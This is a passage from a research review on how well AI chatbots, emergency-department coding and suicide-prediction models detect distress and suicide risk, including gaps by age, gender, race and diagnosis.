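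The odds that the model would acknowledge risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns as the client disclosed more, but it became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. By then the model had more evidence of risk and acknowledged it more often, so the failure was in how it responded.

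### Risk that builds up over a conversation

People may reveal distress over many messages, none of which is alarming alone. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (May 2026) announced a set of tests for such conversations. For the suicide test, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, with both explicit and subtle signs of risk. The clinician-founded company assessed how well six models detected, interpreted and responded to these signs.

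Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score. GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harmful replies, but GeekWire reported that evaluators did not always find it proactive enough. A reply can be harmless without being proactive if it answers only the user's question and doesn't check how they are.

Danielle Schlosser, co-founder of mpathic, told Axios that many systems did fairly well when risk was very explicit, but that "almost all the models struggled with more nuanced risk signals" (Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*). The models did worse on a companion test about eating disorders, in which some users presented warning signs as discipline, fitness or healthy eating. The overall suicide score combines detection, interpretation and response, so it doesn't separately measure how often a model missed subtle signs. Leading AI companies pay mpathic to help improve their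 models, so it has a commercial reason to find that the models still need work.

Common Sense Media (2025) had reached a similar conclusion six months earlier, when it and Stanford researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teen accounts. The assistants had become much better at handling explicit suicide and self-harm content, but consistently failed to recognise signs of other conditions, such as anxiety and depression. According to the assessment, as quoted in Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, models often gave appropriate, scripted answers in brief exchanges, but their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations that resembled teenagers' real use. The testers assessed the assistants' replies as well as their ability to recognise a problem.

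Rein and colleagues also found lower scores in conversations with several user messages (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%). They do not attribute the difference to length, since the longer conversations may have been harder. They separately collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to get bad replies from one small Google model. Thirteen of these involved implicit distress. Reviewers found violations in 18 of the 20, and the most common was that the model had gone along with a user in crisis. Because the sample was small and the testers were trying to cause failures, the result shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

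Anthropic published its own results in December 2025. All of them measure the share of cases in which Claude responded appropriately. The company ran the tests without the system prompt that guides Claude in the consumer app.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
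| Continuing a real conversation from an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 already did well on single messages with clear risk, so its successors had little room to improve. They improved much more in longer conversations, where Opus 4.1 handled 44% of scenarios inappropriately, compared with 14% for Opus 4.5. These scenarios varied in severity and urgency, and Claude had to ask clarifying questions and suggest resources without overdoing it.

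The third test used conversations that people had shared through Claude's feedback button. Messages from real users are rare in this research, though people who send feedback may not be typical. Older Claude models had sometimes handled these conversations badly, so the test measured whether a newer model could change course, not whether it would have noticed the first hint of distress.

Anthropic's single-message test also included ambiguous cases, including indirect expressions of distress, but the post reports results only for cases of clear risk and for harmless requests, which Claude refused less than 0.1% of the time. The 98% and 99% scores are therefore weak evidence of how Claude responds to a user who only hints at distress. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which both scored near the middle of the 25 models in *DistressBench*.

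In May 2026, OpenAI reported gains on cases where the risk became clearer over time. After it changed ChatGPT's training and introduced the safety summaries, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the signs were spread over separate conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

OpenAI did not publish the starting scores, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. If the share of safe replies grew by half, it was at most two thirds beforehand, so ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these cases. OpenAI chose difficult cases, and the failure rate in ordinary use may have been much lower. The test measured whether the final reply was safe, so a model could pass by refusing a risky request without detecting that the user was suicidal.

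### Alarms that respond to the wrong sign

Tests so far suggest that users who are more explicit are more likely to get help. The first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool OpenAI launched in January 2026, found an exception. *Nature Medicine* published the study that February, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) summarises it.

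Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 medical scenarios across 21 specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies, and three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each. The team tested the tool on every scenario under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 interactions. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and obstacles such as a lack of insurance. Most of the study concerned physical illness. The tool recommended too little urgency in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care.

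ChatGPT Health was also supposed to direct users at high risk of suicide to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. These alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described how they intended to hurt themselves. A specific plan is a sign of greater danger, so the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

The study tested the alert that users see. The product did not raise its alarm, which for users is a detection failure, but the test cannot show whether the underlying model recognised the danger. In some of the physical emergencies, the tool's explanation described the warning signs correctly and then reassured the patient anyway. The study examined the product at a single point in time, and OpenAI may have changed the alerts since.

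Rein and colleagues found a different misdirected safeguard while testing Claude Fable 5. The model returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of runs, and how often this happened depended heavily on the kind of distress.

| Type of conversation | Empty replies |
|---|---|
| Escalating agitation | 34.2% |
| Distress triggered by trauma | 20.7% |
| Uncontrolled anger | 15.3% |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.8% |
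| Suicide planning and preparation | 0.8% |
| Masked distress | 0% |

For 46 conversations, the final reply was blank in all three runs, which suggests a fixed filter rather than chance. The filter seems to have reacted more to agitation or hostility than to danger. A user who expressed despair as anger could get no reply, while one who described a suicide plan almost always got an answer. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and they note that the consumer app may not have it. With Fable 5.1, the share of empty replies fell to 1.7%.

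### How far the gap has narrowed

The gap between how well assistants notice explicit and implied distress has probably narrowed since early 2025, but the published figures do not show by how much. *DistressBench*, which provides the best numerical evidence, labels 165 of its 718 conversations (23%) as implicit and the rest as explicit, but does not report separate model scores for the two groups.

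The models' overall scores still limit how badly they could have done on the implicit conversations. The best model at identifying distress averaged 93.3%. Even with a perfect score on the explicit conversations, it would have needed about 71% on the implicit ones to reach that average, since 0.77 × 100 + 0.23 × 71 ≈ 93.3. At least one current model therefore meets most of the criteria for identifying implied distress, though it could still be much worse at this than at identifying explicit distress. For the median score of 82.5%, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 24%, so a model with that score could be far worse on implicit conversations or equally good on both kinds.

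Anthropic's and OpenAI's results suggest progress on risk that emerges gradually. Anthropic's scores rose sharply in longer conversations, and OpenAI's gains followed in 2026. Both sets of results measure the quality of replies, so some of the improvement may come from better responses to signs that earlier models had already noticed. Transluce's results suggest slower progress when distress lies behind a creative or practical request.

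These tests also cover a narrow range of language. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to write as distressed users would, with imperfect grammar and no clinical terms, and one of their 23 categories covers cultural and spiritual crises. But clinicians still wrote the messages, all of them in English. In the study by Judd and colleagues, 79% of the people who worded the clients' messages were White, and nearly all had an advanced degree. A model might learn to recognise the hints that therapists expect but miss a phrase used mainly in another dialect.

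None of the results above compares recall for people who are at the same risk but speak differently. Judd and colleagues break their results down by risk factor, which shows that what a user discloses affects the reply but doesn't show whether dialect or slang does. *DistressBench* reports average scores of 70.7% for conversations with minors and 71.0% for conversations with adults, but that compares ages, not ways of speaking.

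The ChatGPT Health study comes closest to comparing social groups. Changing the patient's stated race or gender had no significant effect, but the confidence intervals were wide, so the study could have missed a meaningful difference. Changing the stated race also does not change how the patient describes feeling hopeless.

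## Whose self-harm goes undetected in health records?

Researchers can count misses in hospital records, which outsiders can rarely do with chatbot conversations. The record of an emergency visit includes diagnostic codes, which hospitals use for billing and statistics, and the chief complaint, which is the main reason for the visit as the triage nurse enters it on arrival. It also includes a lot of free text written by doctors, nurses and social workers. Experts can read all of these notes and decide whether the visit involved self-harm or suicidal thoughts. If it did, but neither the codes nor the chief complaint show this, the visit counts as a miss. The record also gives the patient's age, sex, race and diagnoses, so researchers can compare recall between groups.

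Researchers in several countries have found that codes in health records miss a lot of self-harm. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (Rozova, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which codes identified an average of 35.5% of intentional self-injuries. *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (2026) describes an English study in which official statistics counted far fewer cases than researchers did, although both used the same clinical information. *Identifying Undiagnosed High-Risk Suicidality Cases* (Bode, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of suicidality among visits to Boston Children's Hospital that had no code for it.

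### Younger children and boys

The most detailed comparisons between groups come from three studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), led by the child psychiatrist Juliet Edgcomb. Her team counted a visit as a case if it involved suicidal thoughts, a suicide attempt, preparation for one, or self-injury without intent to die. All three studies used records from 2015 to 2019 from the same Southern California health system. Many patients probably appear in more than one study, so the later results are not independent replications.

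Edgcomb, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies*, reviewed 600 visits by patients aged 10 to 17 and found 284 suicide-related emergencies. Suicide-related codes and complaints together identified 220 of them (77%), while complaints alone identified 45%.
Together, they identified 84% of the cases among girls and 69% among boys. They identified 74% among both Black and Hispanic patients and 78% among White patients, but these differences were not statistically significant, and only 31 of the cases were Black patients.

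The next study was larger and included younger children. Edgcomb, Olde Loohuis and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Pediatric Suicide-Related Emergency Department Visits*, examined 2,702 mental health visits, each by a different patient aged 6 to 17. Two trained reviewers read the notes from each visit. If they disagreed, two child psychiatrists and a psychiatric nurse practitioner reviewed the record separately, then discussed it if they also disagreed. The reviewers found 1,286 cases, and codes and complaints missed 262 of them.

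| Age | Cases | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 | 91 | 37 | 59% |
| 10–12 | 336 | 104 | 69% |
| 13–15 | 457 | 53 | 88% |
| 16–17 | 402 | 68 | 83% |

For sex and race, the study compared groups by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Small differences in AUROC can mean large differences in recall. In the earlier example of two groups with bell-curve scores, the AUROC would be 0.92 for group A and 0.82 for group B, while their recall at a threshold of 1 was 84% and 62%.

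A classifier that used only codes, complaints and basic demographics had an AUROC of 0.923 for girls and 0.869 for boys. It scored 0.901 for White patients, 0.861 for Hispanic patients and 0.859 for Black patients. Edgcomb and colleagues also report that, among young people whose notes showed self-harm or suicidal thoughts, clinicians assigned the relevant codes and complaints less often to Black or Hispanic patients.

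Age may account for part of the racial gap. About 40% of the Black patients were 12 or younger, compared with 31% of the White patients, and codes and complaints worked worst for young children. The difference in AUROC between Black and White patients was 0.042 overall, but 0.024 among children up to 12 and 0.010 among adolescents. The differences within these two age groups are well within the margin of error. The gap between Hispanic and White patients was almost entirely among adolescents.

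The team then gave a second classifier much more of the structured record, including other diagnoses, medications, test orders and whether the hospital had held the patient involuntarily. Recall rose from 79.6% to 92.0%. The AUROC rose to 0.961 for boys, 0.965 for Black patients and 0.980 for Hispanic patients, with only the last slightly above the 0.973 for White patients. But the false-alarm rate also rose, from 1.5% to 10.6%. In this sample, that meant about 160 fewer misses and 130 more false alarms, a reasonable trade when nearly half of all visits are cases. If 150 of 100,000 people were at risk, as in the earlier example, the same change would find about 19 more of them and add about 9,000 false alarms.

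The studies cannot establish why clinicians left out the codes. Edgcomb and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including billing practices, stigma and clinicians' biases. Clinicians may doubt that a young child understands death well enough to be suicidal. Impulsive or aggressive behaviour, which is more common in boys, may also make suicidal thoughts seem less important, so a clinician may record only a behaviour problem.

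### Autism and other diagnoses

The largest study, *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues, 2026), covered 3,828 visits and 28,861 clinical notes. Detection from codes and complaints alone was worse for boys (AUROC 0.817) than for girls (0.902), and the overall AUROC was 0.865.

Detection was less accurate for boys aged 6 to 12 than for adolescent boys (AUROC 0.753 versus 0.847), but about equally accurate for girls in the same two age groups (0.903 and 0.902). Among Hispanic boys aged 6 to 12, the AUROC was only 0.684. For Black boys of that age it was 0.754, almost the same as for all boys their age, which gives little sign of an additional racial gap. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.58 to 0.79 for the Hispanic boys and 0.63 to 0.88 for the Black boys.

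Edgcomb and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the missed cases in the notes. They used 724 visits to develop their methods, including the model's instructions, and the other 3,104 to train and test the classifiers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rated each note from −3 (self-harm or suicidal thoughts definitely absent) to +3 (definitely present). Each visit received the highest rating given to any of its notes, so one clear mention by a social worker could give the visit a high rating even if no one else mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. A classifier then combined that rating with all the structured data.

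The combined classifier had an AUROC of 0.977, the highest of the ten versions tested. A version that used all the structured data but not the notes had an AUROC of 0.965, so most of the gain over codes and complaints did not require a language model. The table shows how the combined classifier changed the results for patients with different diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Codes and complaints | All structured data plus Llama |
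|---|---|---|
| Intellectual disability | 0.568 | 0.933 |
| Disruptive or impulse control disorder | 0.703 | 0.858 |
| Psychotic disorder | 0.718 | 0.867 |
| Autism | 0.736 | 0.936 |
| ADHD | 0.809 | 0.956 |
| Depression | 0.896 | 0.963 |

For patients with an intellectual disability, codes and complaints may have detected self-harm no better than chance. The full sample included only 66 of these patients, and the confidence interval ran from 0.41 to 0.73. The results for autism are more certain because 468 patients had that diagnosis. Adding more information improved detection for every group in the table, but detection remained noticeably worse for patients with disruptive or psychotic disorders than for those with depression.

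Clinicians may record a suicidal crisis under the diagnosis they already know about, for example as disturbed behaviour in an autistic child. A complaint field with room only for the main reason for a visit would also miss suicidal patients who come in for something else. *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviours Among Autistic Adults*, a review of 16 charts from a psychiatric emergency department, found that suicidal thoughts or behaviour were not always the presenting issue. These omissions matter more because emergency visits for suicidal thoughts and self-harm are more common among autistic young people than among others, according to *Improving Emergency Department Care for Suicidality in Autism*.

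### When the task is to predict a later suicide

Other research uses health records to predict who will attempt suicide or die by it. In 2021, R. Yates Coley and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente, a US health care organisation, published an influential study of racial gaps in these predictions. They used data from nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits at seven health systems from 2009 to 2017. Their models estimated the risk of suicide within 90 days of a visit from the patient's demographics, diagnoses, prescriptions, use of care and answers to a depression questionnaire. They trained the models on half the patients and tested them on the other half.

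When set to flag the riskiest 10% of visits, the main model caught 62% of the visits that preceded a suicide among White patients, compared with 10% among Black patients and 28% among patients whose race was missing from the record. The AUROC was 0.828 for White patients but only 0.599 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The model performed well for Hispanic and Asian patients.

The worst results are based on few cases. Across the whole dataset, only 65 visits by Black patients and 21 by American Indian or Alaska Native patients preceded a suicide, and about half of those would have been in the test data. The confidence interval for the 10% recall ran from 0 to 23%, but even 23% is far below the recall for White patients.

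Suicide was also less common after Black patients' visits, at 0.56 per 10,000 compared with 2.65 for White patients. A model may give lower scores to a group with fewer suicides, and fewer of that group's cases will then pass a shared threshold. That can't fully explain the gap, because the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was also poor for Black patients. Psychiatric News (2021) reported that Coley's team suggested health records predict suicide less well when patients have had less access to care. The team also raised the possibility that clinicians were biased and that some suicides were misclassified as other deaths.

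Later studies have not found a consistent pattern. The preprint *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Machine Learning Prediction Models of Suicide Attempts* tested models on patients aged 15 to 85 at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system. The models predicted suicide attempts over the following 18 months in three groups: 1.2 million general outpatients, about 13,000 psychiatric emergency patients and about 8,000 psychiatric inpatients. The models consistently performed better for male patients than for female patients, the reverse of the UCLA result.

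Race alone made no consistent difference to the models' performance in the preprint. Among outpatients, the AUROC was higher for White than for Hispanic patients, but in the psychiatric emergency department it was highest for Asian patients. Differences were clearer when the researchers considered race and gender together. Among outpatients, the models did better for White men than for White or Hispanic women on every measure, including recall. Flags were also correct more often for Black men than for Black women, and for Hispanic men than for Hispanic women.

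One possible reason for the conflict with UCLA is that the Boston models used diagnostic codes to determine who had attempted suicide. If codes miss more men than women, as they missed more boys than girls at UCLA, men with uncoded attempts would be counted as not having attempted suicide. The models' failures to flag these men would not count as errors, so recall for men would look better than it was. The two projects also studied different age groups and tasks, so both results could be correct.

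Other studies found little or no racial gap. Healio (2023) reported that a model studied by Santiago Papini and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente predicted suicide attempts well across races and ethnicities. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* (2024) tested a model for adolescents. Its AUROC was 0.79 for Black patients and 0.82 for White patients, and 0.79 for girls and 0.75 for boys. Neither difference was statistically significant, though only 116 of the 549 patients who attempted suicide were male.

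*Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to Coley's finding about American Indian patients. Haroz's team worked with the White Mountain Apache Tribe and tested two existing models on about 332,000 visits to an Indian Health Service facility. In this dataset, 94% of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native. The team expected both models to lose accuracy in this new population.

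The Mental Health Research Network model performed well, with an AUROC of 0.81 for suicide attempts within 90 days and 0.86 for deaths. The Vanderbilt University model performed worse, at 0.68 and 0.63. The facility's existing screening, which relied on questionnaires, diagnoses of suicidal ideation and past attempts, had an AUROC of 0.66 for attempts and identified none of the deaths. The figures for attempts are more reliable because the study included only 37 deaths.

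To catch about 35% of the visits that preceded an attempt, staff would have had to evaluate 50 flagged visits per true case with the better model and 39 with screening, a difference within the margin of error. Lowering the model's threshold could raise the share caught to 70% of those visits, with 123 evaluations per true case, but screening had no threshold that staff could lower.

Small samples make these disagreements hard to resolve. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (2026) found lower recall for Black and Hispanic patients, including zero recall for Black patients in some tests. But one of its test sets contained 12 Black patients who had attempted suicide, and another contained only one, so recall for Black patients in that set could only be 0% or 100%.

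### From clinicians' notes to a user's own words

The UCLA studies provide good evidence that codes and complaints miss some young people more than others, but weaker evidence that an AI assistant would miss the same people. Hospital staff chose the codes and complaints, so the misses began with their choices rather than with a model's reading of patients' language. The studies don't show whether classifiers are also less accurate when they analyze men's own words. An AI system would reproduce the gap most directly if its developers used such codes as training labels.

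Llama did well with the notes, but that task is also easier than detecting a crisis in a chat. A clinician had usually examined the patient, asked questions and recorded the answers in professional language. An assistant may receive one vague sentence from someone whom nobody has asked about suicide.

Even expert reviewers can't find distress that isn't recorded in the notes. If a boy denied having suicidal thoughts and nobody doubted him, the reviewers would have counted his visit as a non-case. Edgcomb and colleagues acknowledge that notes depend on the writer's biases and on how comfortable the child felt disclosing. They also cite research in which Black preadolescents were less likely than others to report suicidal thoughts, despite similar histories of attempts. True recall may therefore be lower than the studies report, especially for groups that disclose less. All three studies also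 included only visits with some sign of a mental health problem, such as a psychiatric diagnosis or a nurse's suspicion.

The prediction studies are further removed from what an assistant does. Coley's study would count a correct crisis flag as a false alarm if the person was in great distress but never attempted suicide. The prediction models also relied on years of diagnoses and prescriptions, which are sparse for people with little access to care. An assistant that reads only the conversation would not have that weakness, but it would also lack the information in those records.

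The Australian study by Rozova and colleagues is more relevant to atypical wording. Their system looks for self-harm in triage notes, the short and often misspelled texts that nurses type when patients arrive. It caught 79% of cases in test data from the Melbourne hospital where the team developed it, but 73% at a regional hospital about 150 km away. The regional notes described different kinds of self-harm, and the words that mattered most to the classifier appeared in different proportions. Spelling and abbreviations did not seem to explain the drop. A new model trained only on regional notes needed six years of them to match the original performance.

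One patient the system missed had a history of autism and, according to the nurse, was not forthcoming. The nurse described the self-harm in everyday words instead of the usual clinical term. The system gave the note a probability of 0.0002, below its threshold of 0.32. Lowering the threshold enough to catch this patient would have meant flagging almost everyone. The system relied on words and short phrases, and a modern language model might well have understood the note.

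## Is men's distress harder for classifiers to read than women's?

At the UCLA hospitals, codes and complaints missed more boys than girls, but hospital staff had chosen those codes, whereas an AI assistant works from what users write themselves. There is now good evidence that classifiers recognise emotions less accurately in men's writing than in women's. It is much less certain whether they also miss more men at risk of suicide, because hardly anyone has tested this.

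### Do men show depression differently?

Since the 1990s, some psychiatrists have argued that depression in men often appears as anger, heavy drinking or risk-taking, with less of the usual sadness. Clinicians call these externalising symptoms. Standard questionnaires mostly ask about internal symptoms, according to *Gender-Sensitive Depression Scales* (2026), a review of screening tools designed for men. If developers use such a questionnaire to label their data, a man whose depression shows mainly as anger may be labelled healthy.

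The best-known evidence comes from *The Experience of Symptoms of Depression in Men vs Women* (Martin, Neighbors and Griffith, 2013), which used questions from a large US survey to build two new scales. On the scale that included male-type symptoms, 26.3% of men and 21.9% of women met the criteria for depression. On the scale that combined those symptoms with traditional ones, 30.6% of men and 33.3% of women met the criteria, and the difference was not statistically significant.

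These results depend on what counts as a symptom. Men reported more anger attacks, substance abuse and risk-taking, so using a scale that counts those behaviours will classify more men as depressed, even if some of them are angry or drink heavily for other reasons. Martin and colleagues called for more research into which symptoms describe men's depression. Their survey also gives little support to the idea that men typically withdraw. PsychiatryOnline reported that men were more likely to report anger and risk-taking than withdrawal from friends.

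Other studies suggest that the differences are modest. *Differences in the expression of symptoms in men versus women with depression* (Cavanagh, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) pooled earlier research and found that changes in appetite or weight were more common in women by only a fifth of a standard deviation, and sleep problems by about half that. It still recommended checking depressed men for substance misuse, risk-taking and poor impulse control. *Symptom endorsement in men versus women with a diagnosis of depression* (Cavanagh, Wilson and colleagues, 2016) found differences on only three symptoms. Women more often reported changes in appetite or weight, and men more often reported misuse of alcohol and of other substances. The difference in substance misuse could mean only that more depressed men also have a drinking or drug problem.

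The strongest challenge comes from *Masculine depression and acute mental health burden* (von Zimmermann, Weinland and colleagues, 2026), a study of 91 men and 72 women in hospital for depression in Germany. The patients completed the Male Depression Risk Scale, which covers anger, drinking, drug use, risk-taking, suppressed emotion and physical symptoms. The median score was 1.60 out of 7 for men and 1.80 for women, which was not a significant difference. Patients with high scores had more severe psychological symptoms overall, so the scale measured something important, but not something specific to men. Everyone in the study was an inpatient, so the result may not apply to men who never seek treatment.

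The American diagnostic manual now discusses sex differences in depression, but *Further Validation Study of the Gender-Specific Binary Depression Screening Version (GIDS-15)* (2025) stresses that clinicians should expect symptoms typical of either sex in both men and women. A detector that treated anger as the male sign of distress and sadness as the female one would therefore misread many people, and a better one would take both seriously in anyone.

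### How records describe people who died by suicide

Men account for about 80% of suicides in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) keeps a national database of violent deaths that includes short accounts based on police and coroners' reports. *Language that could be clues to suicide differ between men and women* (Ober, 2024) describes a UCLA-led analysis of 271,998 suicides over 17 years, co-authored by the psychologist Vickie Mays.

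Women's records contained far more language about mood, psychological state and treatment. Men's records more often mentioned job loss, alcohol, money problems and unusual behaviour shortly before the death. Some mental health terms, including "agitation" and "undiagnosed", were more common in men's records. When men's records mentioned mental health problems, they were less likely to mention treatment.

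If men at risk also bring these problems to an AI assistant, some may ask about debts or a job application without saying how they feel, and models often simply answer such practical requests. But these records are weak evidence of how the men would have described their own troubles, because police officers, coroners and public health workers wrote them.

The database's rules also affect who appears distressed. *Research Domain Criteria and Deaths by Suicide* (Cochran, Chance and colleagues, 2026) examined 72,585 deaths from 2020 and 2021. Coders could record a depressed mood only if a report used words such as "sad", "blue" or "unhappy". Their manual explicitly excluded "angry", "agitated" and "anxious". Cochran and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small model, to rate symptoms in the written accounts from 0 to 10, and counted scores of 4 or more as clinically relevant.

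| Evidence of distress | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Coded mental health problem | 59.3% | 40.5% |
| Coded depressed mood | 28.8% | 27.7% |
| Clinically relevant symptoms in the coroner's account, as rated by Llama | 93.9% | 89.6% |

The gap between men and women was 19 percentage points in coded mental health problems, but 4 points in Llama's ratings of the coroners' accounts. This suggests that many men without a recorded disorder had still shown signs of distress. However, the prompt told Llama that each account described a suicide, which probably encouraged high ratings, and the team did not check the ratings against clinicians' judgments of the same accounts.

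Two results also fit poorly with the idea that men's distress is hidden behind anger. Coders recorded a depressed mood almost equally often for men and women, but the rate should have been much lower for men if the ban on words such as "angry" had mainly affected them. Llama also flagged clinically relevant problems with arousal, which includes anxiety and agitation, in 67.5% of women's accounts and 54.3% of men's.

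Newer official figures show the same pattern. In *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, the CDC's report on 2023, 65.5% of the women and 46.2% of the men had a current diagnosed mental health problem, but the shares with depressed mood were nearly equal, at 26.2% and 25.8%. Women were also much more likely to have been in treatment, so some of the difference in diagnoses probably reflects their greater contact with doctors.

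Arseniev-Koehler, Wang and colleagues tested for an undercount more directly in 2026. They trained a language model to predict the database's mental health codes from the coroners' accounts. About 28% of the people whom coders had not recorded as distressed had evidence in their accounts that should have changed the code. The preliminary results suggest that the coding was uneven across racial and ethnic groups, but not between men and women. The undercount therefore looks real, but this study does not suggest that it is worse for men.

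### Posts labelled by the people who wrote them

Death records contain other people's descriptions. To test how well classifiers detect emotion in men's own words, researchers need to know each writer's gender and what the writer felt. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,711,514 English posts written between 2011 and 2019 by 146,883 people on TalkLife, a social network for sharing feelings. Users had stated their gender and tagged each post with a mood.

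The researchers chose 16 mood tags, grouped them into five emotions, and classed each as positive or negative. Before the main analysis, they registered two opposite hypotheses. Classifiers might do worse on women's writing, because women are often under-represented in training data, or on men's, because men tend to find it harder to describe their feelings.

They measured two types of error:

- A valence error occurs when the classifier reverses the sentiment, for example by calling a sad post positive.
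- A salience error occurs when it calls an emotional post neutral.

Each error rate excludes posts with the other type of error. Suppose a classifier labels 40 of 100 sad posts negative, 40 neutral and 20 positive. The salience error rate is 40 out of the 80 posts labelled neutral or negative, or 50%, and the valence error rate is 20 out of the 60 labelled positive or negative, or 33%. Salience errors on negative posts are the closest equivalent to a missed crisis, because the classifier has overlooked the distress altogether.

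The main analysis covered nine classifiers, including small neural networks and older dictionary methods that count emotional words. Valence errors were significantly higher for men in all 18 combinations of classifier and sentiment, 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and emotion, and 115 of 144 combinations of classifier and mood tag. They were not significantly higher for women in any combination.

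Smirnov and colleagues also tested nine large language models, though this test was not part of their registered plan. All nine made more errors of both types on men's posts. The largest had about 30 billion parameters. To protect users' privacy, the team ran every model on its own computers instead of sending posts to outside companies. The study therefore did not test the largest commercial models, which may or may not have the same gap.

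People also misread emotion in men's writing more often than in women's. The team reanalysed a separate dataset of 1,001 writers' descriptions of emotional events, in which the emotion word had been removed and five annotators guessed the emotion behind each description. The annotators were wrong 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. Taking the majority vote for each description reduced the error rates to 23.4% and 18.2%, but the gap remained. Nobody had told the annotators the writers' gender, so they could not simply have applied a stereotype to a name or pronoun.

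Annotators may misread men's writing, and classifiers may then learn their mistakes. Or men's texts may contain less information about how the writer feels, in which case even a perfect reader would make more mistakes on them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Better labels would help with the first problem, but the second would require an assistant to ask users how they are, which a classifier reading TalkLife posts cannot do.

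### Why was the gap small for anger and large for loneliness?

"Annoyed", "Frustrated" and "Angry" had the smallest gaps of all 16 tags, while "Lonely" had one of the largest. This is contrary to what one might expect if men often express distress through anger, which is that classifiers would struggle most with men's angry posts.

Smirnov and colleagues measured each gap by dividing the share of women's posts that a classifier classified correctly by the share of men's, then subtracting 1. The table gives the average gap across classifiers for some of the negative moods. The last column applies each gap to a hypothetical classifier that is correct on 80 of every 100 posts by women.

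| Mood tag | Average gap | Men's posts read correctly, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Furious | 0.166 | 69 |
| Lonely | 0.155 | 69 |
| Anxious | 0.124 | 71 |
| Sad | 0.086 | 74 |
| Angry | 0.053 | 76 |
| Frustrated | 0.041 | 77 |
| Annoyed | 0.038 | 77 |

One possible reason is that irritated people of any gender tend to use plainly negative words, while a lonely person may only mention having no plans for the weekend. If men leave out the feeling itself more often than women do, their lonely posts would look neutral. The researchers did not test this, and the large gap for "Furious" makes it hard to conclude that men's anger is generally easy to read.

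The small gap for "Angry" also doesn't refute the clinical claim. Suppose a depressed man writes a bitter post about his boss and tags it "Angry". A classifier that labels the post negative is scored as correct, even though it has found no sign of depression. A crisis detector would have to recognise that the anger might come from despair, which this test did not measure.

### Signs of suicidal thoughts in helpline chats

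Sahar, an Israeli online helpline, provides evidence closer to an actual crisis. Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, analysed 17,564 of its Hebrew chats from 2017 to 2021. The helpline's volunteers reported that users explicitly expressed suicidal ideation in 18% of chats with women and girls and 17% of chats with men and boys.

The researchers compiled lists of phrases for 20 possible signs of risk, such as hopelessness, and counted how often each sign appeared in a chat. They then estimated, separately for each gender, how strongly each sign was associated with explicit ideation. An odds ratio above 1 means that chats with more of a sign's phrases were more likely to include explicit ideation.

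| Sign | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Previous suicide attempt | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| Hopelessness | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| Self-harm | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Feeling excluded or unneeded | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Loneliness | 1.07 | not significant |
| Depression | not significant | 1.03 |

The three strongest signs were the same for men and women, with nearly equal odds ratios. This is some reassurance that a detector that recognises hopelessness and past attempts would pick up useful evidence about both.

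The differences further down the table are less certain. Grimland and colleagues did not test whether the men's and women's odds ratios differed. The sample also had more than twice as many chats with women, which makes weak associations easier to detect among them, and the one for loneliness was only just significant. Men may also have expressed loneliness in phrases that were not on the list. That would fit the TalkLife result, but the studies differ too much in language and method for one to confirm the other.

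Timing may matter too. Among women, loneliness was associated with explicit ideation from the first fifth of the chat. Among men, depression became a significant sign only towards the end, and the link with feeling excluded also grew stronger as chats went on. Grimland and colleagues suggest that men may open up gradually. If so, a detector that judged only the first few messages could miss more men. However, the volunteers' questions may have drawn out some of what the men said.

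The study has less evidence on externalising symptoms. Impulsivity was one of the 20 signs but was not significant for either gender, and anger is not among the signs named in the paper. The outcome was an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, so anyone who only hinted at them counted as not at risk.

### From emotions to crises

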